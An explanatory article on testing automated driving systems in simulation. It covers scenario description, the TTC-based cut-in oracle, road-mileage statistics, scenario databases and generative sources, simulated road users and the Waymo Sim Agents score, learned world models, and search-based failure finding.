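# Testing the safety of automated driving systems in simulation: surrogate models, scenario coverage and the missing metrics

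## What is a simulated safety test, and why is road driving not enough?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. That task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens there. Developers test these systems on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation, where a computer generates the road, the traffic and often the signals that the vehicle's sensors would produce. Under UN rules adopted in June 2026, manufacturers must support their case with all three kinds of testing (UN News, 2026).

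A simulated safety test has five parts. The *system under test* is the driving software, sometimes together with the computer or vehicle it runs on. The *scenario* is the traffic situation the system must handle. The *simulator* computes, step by step, how that situation develops and what the sensors register. The *test oracle* is the rule for deciding whether a run passed or failed, and the *verdict* is the result for one run. Engineers call the vehicle that the system drives the *ego vehicle*, to distinguish it from other traffic.

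### Automation levels and operating conditions

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5. At level 2, the car both steers and controls its speed, but a human must watch the road. UN Regulation No. 171, from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers these systems and makes drivers responsible for the vehicle at all times. At level 3, the system watches the road itself but may ask a human to take over. A level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi in a single city, never needs a human within its stated conditions, and a level 5 system would drive anywhere a person can. The term automated driving system (ADS) covers levels 3 to 5.

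Whether a system is level 2 or level 3 affects what a test can establish. An attentive driver may rescue a level 2 car from a software mistake, so a simulation of the software alone cannot give the car's crash rate. From level 3 upwards, the software has to drive without help, at least until a human takes over. Researchers often study both kinds of system with the same methods. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 32 papers whose test subjects ranged from automatic emergency braking, a level 0 function, to level 4 software. A published result about "automated driving" may therefore concern a much simpler product than a driverless taxi.

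The stated conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the developer designed the system, are called its operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, road category and geographical area among the conditions that an ADS must recognise. When the vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD, the ADS must bring it to a safe stop.

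The ODD also determines which tests make sense. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) compares a motorway system with a system for parking garages. Tests of the motorway system must describe road geometry and weather, while tests of the parking system must describe the building and can perhaps ignore the weather.

### One cut-in, from description to verdict

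A common test case on motorways is the cut-in, in which a car from the next lane moves in front of the ego vehicle. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) built a test campaign around cut-ins to check whether a safety model could rank the avoidable ones by difficulty. Engineers describe such situations at three levels of detail, which Menzel and colleagues proposed because people analyse hazards in words, but machines require numerical values to run the tests.

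A *functional scenario* is a description in ordinary language, such as "the ego vehicle drives along a two-lane motorway, and a slower car in the next lane moves in front of it." Experts can discuss such a description but can't run it in a simulator.

A *logical scenario* replaces the verbal description with parameters and gives each one a range. For the cut-in, the ego vehicle might travel at 25 to 36 metres per second and the other car at 15 to 30, with a gap of 5 to 60 metres between them when the other car enters the lane. The scenario can also include conditions, such as requiring the other car to be slower, and a probability distribution for each range. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of an industry standard for writing scenarios, warns that some combinations of duration, distance and speed are physically impossible, so ranges alone may allow scenarios that could not happen.

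A *concrete scenario* fixes every parameter. For example, the ego vehicle travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the other car at 20, with a gap of 25 metres between them. A simulator can run only concrete scenarios. If each of these three parameters can take 20 values, one logical scenario contains 8,000 concrete ones. A more realistic cut-in with ten parameters, including the road's curvature, the rain and the other car's sideways speed, contains about 10 trillion at 20 values each.

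The concrete scenario leaves the ego vehicle's reaction open, since that is what the test is meant to reveal. To turn it into a test case, Menzel and colleagues add the expected behaviour, and this is where the oracle comes in. The simplest oracle for a cut-in fails every run that ends in a collision. That is too strict, because a car can cut in so closely that no braking would help. UN Regulation No. 157, the UNECE rule for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h, handles the problem with time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or path. The system must avoid the collision if, as the other car enters the lane,

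TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the speed difference between the two vehicles.

To derive the formula, suppose the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² after an effective delay of 0.35 seconds. It closes the gap by 0.35 × v during the delay and by another v²/(2 × 6) while braking to eliminate the speed difference. Dividing the total distance by v gives a time, which is the right-hand side above.

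In the example, the speed difference is 10 metres per second, so the threshold is 1.18 seconds. A gap of 25 metres gives a TTC of 2.5 seconds, which is above the threshold, so a collision would count as a failure. A gap of 10 metres gives a TTC of 1.0 second, which is below it, so the same collision would not breach this rule. The duty also applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

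### Open loop, closed loop, and what is real

In an *open-loop* test, engineers feed the software a fixed sequence of recorded inputs and check its outputs. For example, the recording may come from a drive in which a human braked late when another car cut in. New software might brake a second earlier, but the next recorded image would still show the gap that the human's braking produced. The test can show whether the software detected the other car, but not whether the ego vehicle would have hit it. Zhong and colleagues left simulations built on recorded data out of their survey partly because they quickly become unrealistic once the ego vehicle departs from the recorded path.

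In a *closed-loop* test, the system's actions change what it senses next. If the software brakes, the simulator slows the ego vehicle, recalculates the gap and generates new sensor inputs from the new position. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which closed-loop tests and tests without this feedback disagreed about which inputs cause failures.

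Closed-loop tests also differ in how much of the vehicle is physically present. Engineers distinguish four set-ups, illustrated here with the cut-in.

| Set-up | What is real | What is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing; a simplified model stands in for the driving software | The ego vehicle, the other car and the road |
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Sensor signals, vehicle motion, the other car and the road |
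| Hardware-in-the-loop | Physical hardware, such as the control unit that runs the software | The inputs to that hardware, including the approach of the other car |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A complete vehicle, for instance on an empty track | The other car, and sometimes all of the surroundings |

Software-in-the-loop testing is the most popular in academic research, because it needs no vehicle and a laboratory can run many copies at once. However, the name of a test type doesn't fully specify what is simulated. Two laboratories may both report a hardware-in-the-loop test when one connects a real camera and the other sends the control unit a ready-made list of nearby vehicles. Only the first test would fail if the camera overlooked the car cutting in. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore describe a test by six components, each of which can be real or simulated: the road and its conditions,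 the other road users, the sensing, the estimate of the ego vehicle's position, the vehicle's physical response to commands, and the computer with its driving software. Every simulated component is a model that can be wrong, and the resulting difference from the real situation, called the reality gap, can hide real failures or produce false ones.

### How many road miles would be enough?

Road driving avoids the modelling problem because everything in it is real, but fatal crashes are so rare per mile that a test fleet produces very little data on them.

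Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. If miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is about e^(−Fn) for small F. Even a dangerous system can drive n miles without a death by luck, so the usual convention is to rule out only those values of F that would make this less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−Fn) = 0.05 gives Fn = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the death rate per mile after n miles without a death is about 3/n.

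In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to automated vehicles. Later work on testing routinely starts from their figures. US road deaths in 2013 came to 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet does no worse, its operator would need about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Commercial fleets are now much larger and could cover it sooner, but the required mileage is the same. One death along the way would raise it to about 435 million miles.

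All this shows only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. Proving an improvement takes far more driving, because the data must separate two rates that lie close together. If H is the human rate and A the fractional improvement, the formula that Kalra and Paddock use reduces to

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (1 − A) / (A² × H).

Here z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. Since A is squared in the denominator, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the mileage. At 80% power, detecting a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles, and detecting a 5% improvement takes 215 billion. If the operator accepts a 50% chance of detecting the 20% improvement, 5 billion miles are enough. Over 11 billion miles, a fleet that was 20% safer would be involved in about 99 deaths, compared with about 124 for human drivers.

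More frequent events need less driving. These are the requirements that Kalra and Paddock calculated at 95% confidence:

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no event at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
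| Show a 20% improvement (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Road testing can therefore provide useful evidence about crashes in general well before it can provide any about deaths. A low crash rate does not necessarily imply a low death rate, because an ADS may have fewer minor collisions than a human driver and still fail badly in some rare situation.

The exact figures are open to argument. A September 2016 post on the blog Driverless Future argues that the RAND report should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, because a single crash can kill several people. By the blog's figures, this correction lowers the human rate by about 8% and raises the required mileage from 275 million to roughly 300 million. The human rate is also uncertain and changes over time; in the United States it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. It covers all roads and all vehicles,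 including motorcycles, so for an ADS that drives only on motorways an analyst would have to use the human rate on motorways. The required mileage would fall if society agreed to admit vehicles that were probably better than human drivers but might be slightly worse, because the operator would then have to rule out only a larger difference. Even with these changes, a test programme could not drive enough miles before release to compare death rates.

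Software updates add a further difficulty, because the calculation assumes one fixed system with one fixed F. Suppose the hundred-car fleet receives an update every month. Each version then covers about 1.8 million miles, and a month without a death only shows that version's rate to be below about 164 deaths per 100 million miles, some 150 times the human rate. To count the miles driven by earlier versions, the developer has to argue that the update made nothing relevant worse. That is hard to show for a neural network, because retraining it on one kind of situation can alter its response to others. The European Commission's rules do at least require every event that an ADS records to be linked to the software in use at the time.

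Simulation helps here because a developer can repeat a test exactly. The developer can run the 25-metre cut-in on the old and new versions with the same speeds and the same rain, along with thousands of variants. Nobody is at risk if the new version fails.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Developers use simulation both to find failures and to estimate how often failures would occur on the road. A test suite that is good at finding failures can be useless for estimating how often they would occur.

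A tester looking for failures can choose scenarios in any way that works, and a single reproducible collision gives engineers something to fix. Most of the papers in the survey by Zhong and colleagues look for a first failure, more failures or more severe ones. A few, including a study of the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, estimate a failure rate instead.

To estimate a rate, the tester also needs to know how common each scenario is. For cut-ins the calculation is

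failures per mile = cut-ins per mile × Σ p(x) f(x),

where the sum runs over all concrete scenarios x, p(x) is the share of real cut-ins that look like x, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails in x and 0 if it does not. Simulation supplies f. The values of p have to come from observing real traffic.

A search through 1,000 simulated cut-ins might produce 400 collisions, all on a wet road with a very short gap. The 40% is not an estimate of the collision rate on real roads, because the search targeted collisions. If one in 100,000 real cut-ins is like these 400, and the vehicle meets a cut-in every 20 miles, the system will have such a collision about once in 2 million miles. If the true share is one in a million, it will have one about every 20 million miles. The failures and the repair needed are the same in both cases.

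Waymo, the American driverless-taxi company, had reported more than 15 billion simulated miles by the time of the 2021 survey, more than the 11 billion in the RAND calculation. But simulated miles can replace road miles in that calculation only if dangerous situations occur as often in simulation as in real traffic, and the ego vehicle fares in each one as it would on the road.

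## Where do the scenarios and the simulated road users come from?

Testers take scenarios from expert lists, crash records, recorded traffic and generative models. They can control the other road users by replaying recorded movements, writing rules or training a model on human driving.

### Expert lists and the six-layer model

Experts can list situations an ADS should handle even if nobody has recorded them. In PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway driving, engineers sorted possible conflicts by which side of the ego vehicle another object would hit and where that object started. Their scheme leaves out single-vehicle crashes, such as a skid off the road.

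PEGASUS also used a layered description of the surroundings. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) defined the layers in more detail and extended them to cities. The layers are shown below with the cut-in as an example.

| Layer | Typical contents | In a motorway cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Road shape, lane markings, permanent signs, traffic lights | Two lanes and a slight curve |
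| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, vegetation, guardrails | A guardrail |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadwork signs, covered markings | A temporary lane marking |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals | The two cars, their speeds and the gap |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Light, rain, wind, icy or wet road | Rain at dusk |
| 6. Digital information | State of traffic lights, radio messages between vehicles | A warning of a queue ahead |

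Some objects change layers. A tree belongs to layer 2 while it stands beside the road, layer 4 while it is falling, and layer 3 once it lies across the road. Because the layers are separate, engineers can vary one and hold the others fixed, or leave some out. For example, planning software that receives a list of nearby vehicles can be tested without simulating buildings and weather.

An *ontology* turns such a description into a machine-readable vocabulary of objects, properties and relations, such as "drives behind". *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) builds one for city traffic, based on the six layers. Any such vocabulary is limited to the terms that experts think of. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) points out that predefined labels cannot reveal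 a kind of scenario that none of them covers.

### Crash records and recorded traffic

Some scenarios come from records of real crashes. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) starts from 143 crashes between two passenger cars, recorded on video between 2017 and 2023. The researchers kept the most common type, the rear-end crash, and chose the most common value for each surrounding condition, which gave clear weather and daylight. The resulting scenario represents a typical crash, but it omits the fog or darkness that may have made some of the other crashes hard to avoid.

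Crash records also mostly describe human mistakes, such as falling asleep, whereas an ADS may overlook an object that any driver would recognise. Nor do they show how often the same situation ended harmlessly, which a tester has to know to estimate a failure rate.

Recorded traffic can supply scenarios in large numbers. One widely used data set, HighD, covers more than 40,000 kilometres of driving, filmed by drones at six places on German motorways. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) treated each car and truck in the data set in turn as the ego vehicle, which gave them 109,986 views of the surrounding traffic. Their software extracted more than 200,000 examples of ten scenario categories from these views.

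A *scenario database* stores such examples. Each entry has a category, such as "cut-in", and measured speeds and distances. Tags can record other relevant facts, such as a car on the left that prevents the ego vehicle from changing lanes. A tester selects the categories and tags that fit the system's ODD, studies the distributions of the stored speeds and distances, and draws new concrete scenarios from them. The Dutch research organisation TNO runs a database called StreetWise and describes how it generates test scenarios for safety assessment (TNO, 2024). Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, lists other databases, including Safety Pool in Britain, Sakura in Japan, ADScene in France and PEGASUS in Germany. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a common interface, developed by the European project SUNRISE,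 that lets a tester draw on several databases at once.

Even a large database consists mostly of uneventful driving. HighD covers 40,000 kilometres (about 25,000 miles), and at the US road death rate, about 0.0003 deaths would be expected over that distance. To get dangerous cut-ins from such data, a tester has to extend the measured distributions beyond the observed values or search the parameter ranges for combinations that produce them.

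### Generated scenarios

Generative models are another source of dangerous scenarios. A language model can turn a written description, such as a crash report, into a scenario file that a simulator can run. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys this and related uses of large pretrained models. Even an accurate description may leave out the exact speeds and distances, which the model then has to fill in.

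A *diffusion model* generates the movements directly, starting from random noise and removing it in steps until a plausible path remains for every road user. At each step the tester can push the result towards a goal, such as making one chosen car hit the ego vehicle. In *AutoWorld*, Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) tried this with driving software controlling the ego vehicle. The chosen car hit the ego vehicle in 41.8% of cases, compared with 36.1% for Nexus, an earlier diffusion model. Unintended collisions, which spoil a generated scene, fell from 23.7% to 7.0%.

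It is harder to check whether such a collision could really happen. *CCFM* (2026), which describes another collision generator, compares the generated accelerations and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) with recorded ones. This catches cars that move in physically odd ways, but a driver who steers smoothly into the ego vehicle for no reason could still pass. The check also doesn't measure how often people drive like that, so the failure-rate formula still lacks a p(x) for the generated x.

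### Replaying a recording

The simplest way to fill a simulated road with traffic is *log replay*. The new software drives the ego vehicle, while the simulator moves every other road user exactly as in a recording. The scene is at first as realistic as the recording, but the other road users do not react when the ego vehicle departs from its recorded path or speed.

Suppose a car follows 25 metres behind the ego vehicle, both at 30 metres per second. In the recording, the ego vehicle's human driver kept that speed. The new software detects a hazard and slows to 20 metres per second, braking at 3 m/s². A real driver behind would brake too, but the replayed car continues at 30 metres per second and hits the ego vehicle about 4.2 seconds after the braking began, so the test records a collision caused by cautious driving. The opposite error is also possible, because a driver who gave way at a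 junction in the recording will give way again in the replay, however aggressively the new software drives.

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replay heavily overestimates how aggressive real drivers are, because replayed cars never deviate from their course. The error may be small in short tests where the ego vehicle stays close to its recorded path. It grows as the new software drives less like the old software, and such differences are usually the reason for running the test.

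### Road users that react

The alternative is to give each simulated road user a rule for responding to the others. The best-known rule for following another car is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration at every moment to

dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (g/s)²], where g = s₀ + vT + v × Δv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the car's own speed, v₀ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car ahead, and Δv how much faster the car is moving than the one ahead. The constant a is the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable braking rate. The desired gap g is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in a chosen time T, and an extra distance when the car is approaching a slower one. On an empty road the last term in the brackets vanishes and the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. When the actual gap is much smaller than the desired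 one, that term dominates and the car brakes.

An IDM car reacts instantly, is never distracted and can react far more strongly than a person. Suppose the ego vehicle, travelling at 20 m/s, cuts in 25 metres ahead of an IDM car travelling at 30 m/s. With typical settings (v₀ = 36 m/s, T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m, a = 1.5 m/s² and b = 2 m/s²), the desired gap is 134 metres and the formula gives braking of about 42 m/s². That is more than four times what tyres can achieve on a dry road, so the simulator has to cap it. Steady braking at 2 m/s² would avoid the collision. An ADS that cuts in dangerously may therefore look safe, because the traffic behind always makes room. Montali and colleagues call rule-based agents of this kind "overly accommodating".

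Engineers can calibrate a driver model's constants to recorded traffic, but common situations dominate the fit. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that calibrated models match normal behaviour but drastically underestimate the probability of rare, dangerous situations. The paper proposes a formula with one or two parameters for the rare end of the distribution, and reports that this formula fits risky behaviour well.

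Most recent research replaces the rule with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The network receives the map and every road user's recent positions, and outputs probabilities for each one's next movement. The simulator picks one movement for each road user at random according to these probabilities, updates the scene and repeats. A driver at a junction may therefore go in one run and wait in the next.

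Errors build up in this loop because a small mistake puts a simulated car in a position that no human in the data was in, which makes the next prediction worse. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that models with excellent prediction accuracy can behave unsafely or unrealistically once they have to react. Researchers therefore often train the network further in closed loop, for example by reinforcement learning, which makes movements more likely if they led to a good result.

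Missing information causes errors too. Most of these networks receive only boxes for the vehicles and lines for the road, so a network may learn that drivers slow down at some corners without having any data on the wall that blocks their view. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues added lidar data (laser distance measurements) and a network that predicts which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied. In scenes with many hidden road users, their model's collision rate was 14.6%, compared with 58.0% for a similar model that used recorded paths alone.

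They also let separate driving software control the ego vehicle, as a safety test would. The simulated road users and the ego vehicle then collided at a rate of 10.5% with rule-based driving software and 13.1% with a learned driver. These rates are much lower than the 34.5% and 38.3% for Nexus, but still far higher than in real traffic over scenes lasting a few seconds. A tester would have to work out which of the simulated collisions were the ego vehicle's fault.

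### How the Sim Agents score works

Waymo opened its Sim Agents Challenge in 2023 so that researchers could compare simulated road users on the same data. In each test case, the model receives the map and the first 1.1 seconds of a 9.1-second recording, and must simulate the remaining 8 seconds for up to 128 road users. It does this 32 times, because people in the same situation can do different things. Each recording contains only one real outcome, so the score measures how probable that outcome is according to the 32 simulations.

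The comparison uses ten features in the 2025 version, which Waymo's *Sim Agents* page defines:

- Motion: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration.
- Interaction: collisions, distance to the nearest object and TTC.
- Map: leaving the road, distance to the road's edge and running a red light.

For one car's speed, the 32 simulations of 80 time steps each yield 2,560 values, which the scoring software sorts into a histogram. If 10% of them fall into the same bin as the car's real speed at some moment, that moment gets a likelihood of 0.1. The score for the feature is the geometric mean of these likelihoods,

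m = exp[(1/N) × Σ log p(fₜ)],

where N is the number of time steps, fₜ is the real value at step t, and p(fₜ) is the share of simulated values in its bin. For collisions, all that matters is whether each simulation contains one. If the real car did not collide and the simulated one collided in 2 of 32 runs, its score is about 30/32, or 0.94.

A weighted average over the features and test cases then gives a single number. *TerraZero* (2026) reports the weights as 20% for motion, 45% for interaction and 35% for the map. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues list the leading results, all from 2025 and 2026. The last row, from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), is for cars that keep their last speed and direction.

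| Model | Total | Motion | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 | 0.4931 | 0.8143 | 0.9185 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | 0.4919 | 0.8152 | 0.9176 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 0.4944 | 0.8110 | 0.9201 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 | 0.4927 | 0.8129 | 0.9183 |
| Constant speed and direction | 0.3985 | 0.2253 | 0.4327 | 0.4535 |

*RLFTSim* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure for its own model, 0.7867, but assumes a perfect red-light score for every model in the comparison. Its standard error on a similar set of recordings is about 0.0003, so the scores don't show which of the top two models is better. Waymo is not holding a formal challenge in 2026, but its *Challenges* page says the leaderboards remain open.

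### Why a high score says little about rare behaviour

The Sim Agents test set contains 44,920 cases, or about 100 hours of traffic, and some of the recordings overlap. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the data contain few examples of rare behaviour. Suppose that in one case out of 100,000, a driver looking at a phone runs into the ego vehicle. The score for each case lies between 0 and 1, so a model that never produces such a driver loses at most 0.00001 on average, about a thirtieth of the standard error.

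Some entrants to the first challenge deliberately removed simulated futures that contained collisions. Montali and colleagues object that distracted drivers exist, and that a simulation should show a poor ADS sometimes colliding with them. Removing collisions can also remove those that the ADS caused, which makes it look safer than it is.

Errors in the data also distort the score. Daphne Cornelisse examined 5,000 training recordings for a blog post, *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, and found a collision in 4.2% of the recorded paths and a road departure in 16.3%. Nearly all the collisions must be labelling errors, since the recordings show ordinary driving. Cornelisse then scored a hypothetical driver that copied the recorded humans exactly but never crashed or left the road. This driver scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. Part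 of a high score may therefore come from reproducing mistakes in the labels.

The realism score can also rank models differently from their collision rates. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but a higher collision rate than a model that scored 0.725 and had learned mainly by driving among copies of itself. Fewer collisions make a model better for testing only if its simulated road users still make mistakes about as often as people do, and neither number is enough to tell whether they do.

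Testers often need a particular rare behaviour on demand, such as a driver who refuses to give way. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* reports that models that testers cannot steer in this way dominate the top of the leaderboard. Its own steerable model scored 0.7145, but may still be more useful than those models for testing one specific hazard.

### Simulators learned from sensor data

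The models described so far simulate road users as boxes moving on a map. To test the whole driving software, a simulator must also produce what the cameras and lidar would register. Programmers traditionally built the simulated scenes by hand, as in a video game, while learned simulators derive them from recordings.

One method, *neural reconstruction*, fits a three-dimensional model to the images from a recorded drive. The model often consists of many small, soft-edged coloured blobs called Gaussian splats. Software adjusts their positions, colours and transparency until images rendered from the recorded viewpoints match the real ones. The simulator can then render the street from a new viewpoint, such as one metre to the left. The images degrade when the ego vehicle strays too far from the original route, because the cameras never recorded the surfaces that should now be visible. Log replay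 limits behaviour in the same way, because the recording contains only what happened around one particular drive.

A *generative world model* can fill in what is missing by predicting the next sensor readings from the previous ones and the ego vehicle's actions, using a neural network. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive scenes. Waymo's model produces camera images and lidar data, and engineers can control it through driving commands, the layout of the road and traffic, or written instructions such as a change of weather. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road and a flooded cul-de-sac. Waabi, Wayve and NVIDIA also develop learned simulators.

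The announcement says that the model "maintains good realism and consistency" on routes that differ from the recorded one. The company supports this claim with example videos but no published measurements. Measurements do exist for some research models. For *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), a driving world model published in November, fifteen specialists rated generated videos on visual quality, physical plausibility and whether objects kept their identity and location, without knowing which model had made them. The new model was significantly better than three of its four rivals on every criterion. These ratings measure how realistic the videos look to people, but a safety test depends on whether the driving software responds to a generated scene as it would to the real one. A flaw too small for a person to notice could change that response.

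The larger worry is about the rare events that make these simulators attractive. A model trained on ordinary driving has few or no examples of a crash, so it has to extrapolate to generate one. Waymo argues that Genie 3 learned from an extremely large and varied collection of videos, and therefore has knowledge that Waymo's own fleet could not have collected. This argument is reasonable for appearance, since plenty of videos show elephants, but weaker for lidar, which ordinary video does not contain. Waymo trained the model further to turn its knowledge of video into lidar signals, but there may be no real lidar recording of an elephant on the road to compare with the result. The argument is weaker still for behaviour, because the model also makes up how other drivers react to the elephant.

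Developers can invent less by starting from real events. Waymo's model can convert dashcam footage into a simulation that includes all of Waymo's sensors, and the company says this gives the most realistic results. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which builds crash statistics into the generator. The distribution of impact points on its simulated cars closely matches that in real crashes. Most generated scenarios lack this check, though crashes with the same impact points can still differ in how the drivers came to collide.

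## How are dangerous scenarios found among so many?

Simulating every possible scenario would take far too long. The cut-in with ten parameters contains ten billion concrete scenarios even with only ten values per parameter instead of 20. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran 2,000 randomly varied cut-ins on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The runs took 26 hours, or about 47 seconds each. At that pace, ten billion runs would take one machine about 15,000 years and cost around $160 million in cloud computing.

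None of the 2,000 runs ended in a collision, so random sampling can use up a day of computing without finding anything for engineers to fix. Search methods do better because they use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones.

### Search-based testing, step by step

Search-based testing treats the choice of scenarios as an optimisation problem. Sorokin, Munaro and Safin (2023) present *OpenSBT*, an open-source tool for this, and try it on an automatic emergency braking system. The car under test drives along a straight road, and a pedestrian who was hidden from view starts to cross. The search varies three parameters: the car's speed (1 to 22 m/s), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 3 m/s) and the distance between them when the pedestrian starts walking (0 to 60 metres).

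The search needs a *fitness function*, which scores how dangerous each run was. Nearly all early runs pass, so a pass-or-fail result would not show the algorithm which ones came close to a collision. The braking example scores each run on the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian and on the car's speed at that moment. The search algorithm, NSGA-II (non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II), handles both scores at once, so the tester doesn't have to decide how to weigh distance against speed.

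The algorithm first draws an *initial sample*, for instance 20 scenarios, and simulates each one. A common way to draw the sample is Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into 20 slices and draws one value from each, so that the scenarios don't bunch together by chance.

Next, the algorithm ranks the results. One scenario *dominates* another if it is at least as dangerous on both scores and more dangerous on at least one. Suppose four of the runs gave these results:

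| Scenario | Smallest distance | Car's speed at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 m | 3 m/s |
| B | 0.5 m | 9 m/s |
| C | 1 m | 7 m/s |
| D | 2 m | 12 m/s |

B dominates C, because in B the car passed closer to the pedestrian and was going faster than in C. Nothing dominates A, B or D, so these three share the first rank and C is in the second. If a rank has more members than the algorithm can keep, it gives priority to those whose scores lie far from the others, as *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) explains. This keeps the scenarios varied.

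The algorithm then produces new scenarios from the best old ones. *Selection* picks two scenarios at random and makes the better one a parent. *Crossover* combines two parents, so a child might have the first parent's car speed of 12 m/s and the second parent's starting distance of 30 metres. *Mutation* adds small random changes, such as raising the pedestrian's speed from 1.5 to 1.7 m/s. The algorithm simulates the children, ranks them together with their parents, keeps the best 20 and repeats until the time runs out. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) applied the same three operations to Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu.

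Scenario D has a top rank although the car missed the pedestrian by two metres. Sorokin and colleagues therefore add a separate rule that picks out the failures, in this case a distance of zero while the car is still moving. The population has a fixed size, so a scenario that caused a collision may drop out when the algorithm finds worse ones. OpenSBT therefore saves each failure in an *archive*. It also summarises the failures as simple conditions on the parameters. In the braking example, one condition was a car speed below 8.33 m/s (30 km/h).

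Such a search can be small. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) searched for failures of a pedestrian-warning system with a population of 10 scenarios and a limit of 150 minutes. An earlier study with the same settings had found that NSGA-II outperformed random search within that time.

NSGA-II is still in use. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses it to set up traffic in which several automated vehicles affect one another. In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) analyse more than 32,000 simulated tests of a lane-keeping system. Three search tools, one based on NSGA-II, had generated winding roads for these tests to push the car out of its lane.

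### Bayesian optimisation and adaptive stress testing

Bayesian optimisation suits simulations that are too slow for many generations of scenarios. After each run, it fits a statistical model to all the results so far. This is one use of surrogate models, which the next section explains. The model predicts a score for any untried scenario and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The search then runs a scenario that is predicted to be dangerous or whose prediction is still very uncertain. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, warn that adaptive searches built on such models work mainly in simple scenarios and become inefficient with many parameters.

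The number of parameters grows quickly once road users can change their behaviour during a run. A pedestrian who can change speed and direction every tenth of a second adds 200 parameters over ten seconds. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) notes that many search methods scale poorly to such problems and rely on a few parameters chosen by hand.

*Adaptive stress testing* builds a scenario as the simulation runs, with the aim of finding the most likely way for the system to fail. At each time step, an algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor's measurement. The algorithm is trained by reinforcement learning to choose disturbances that lead to a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrated the method on a system that prevents collisions between aircraft.

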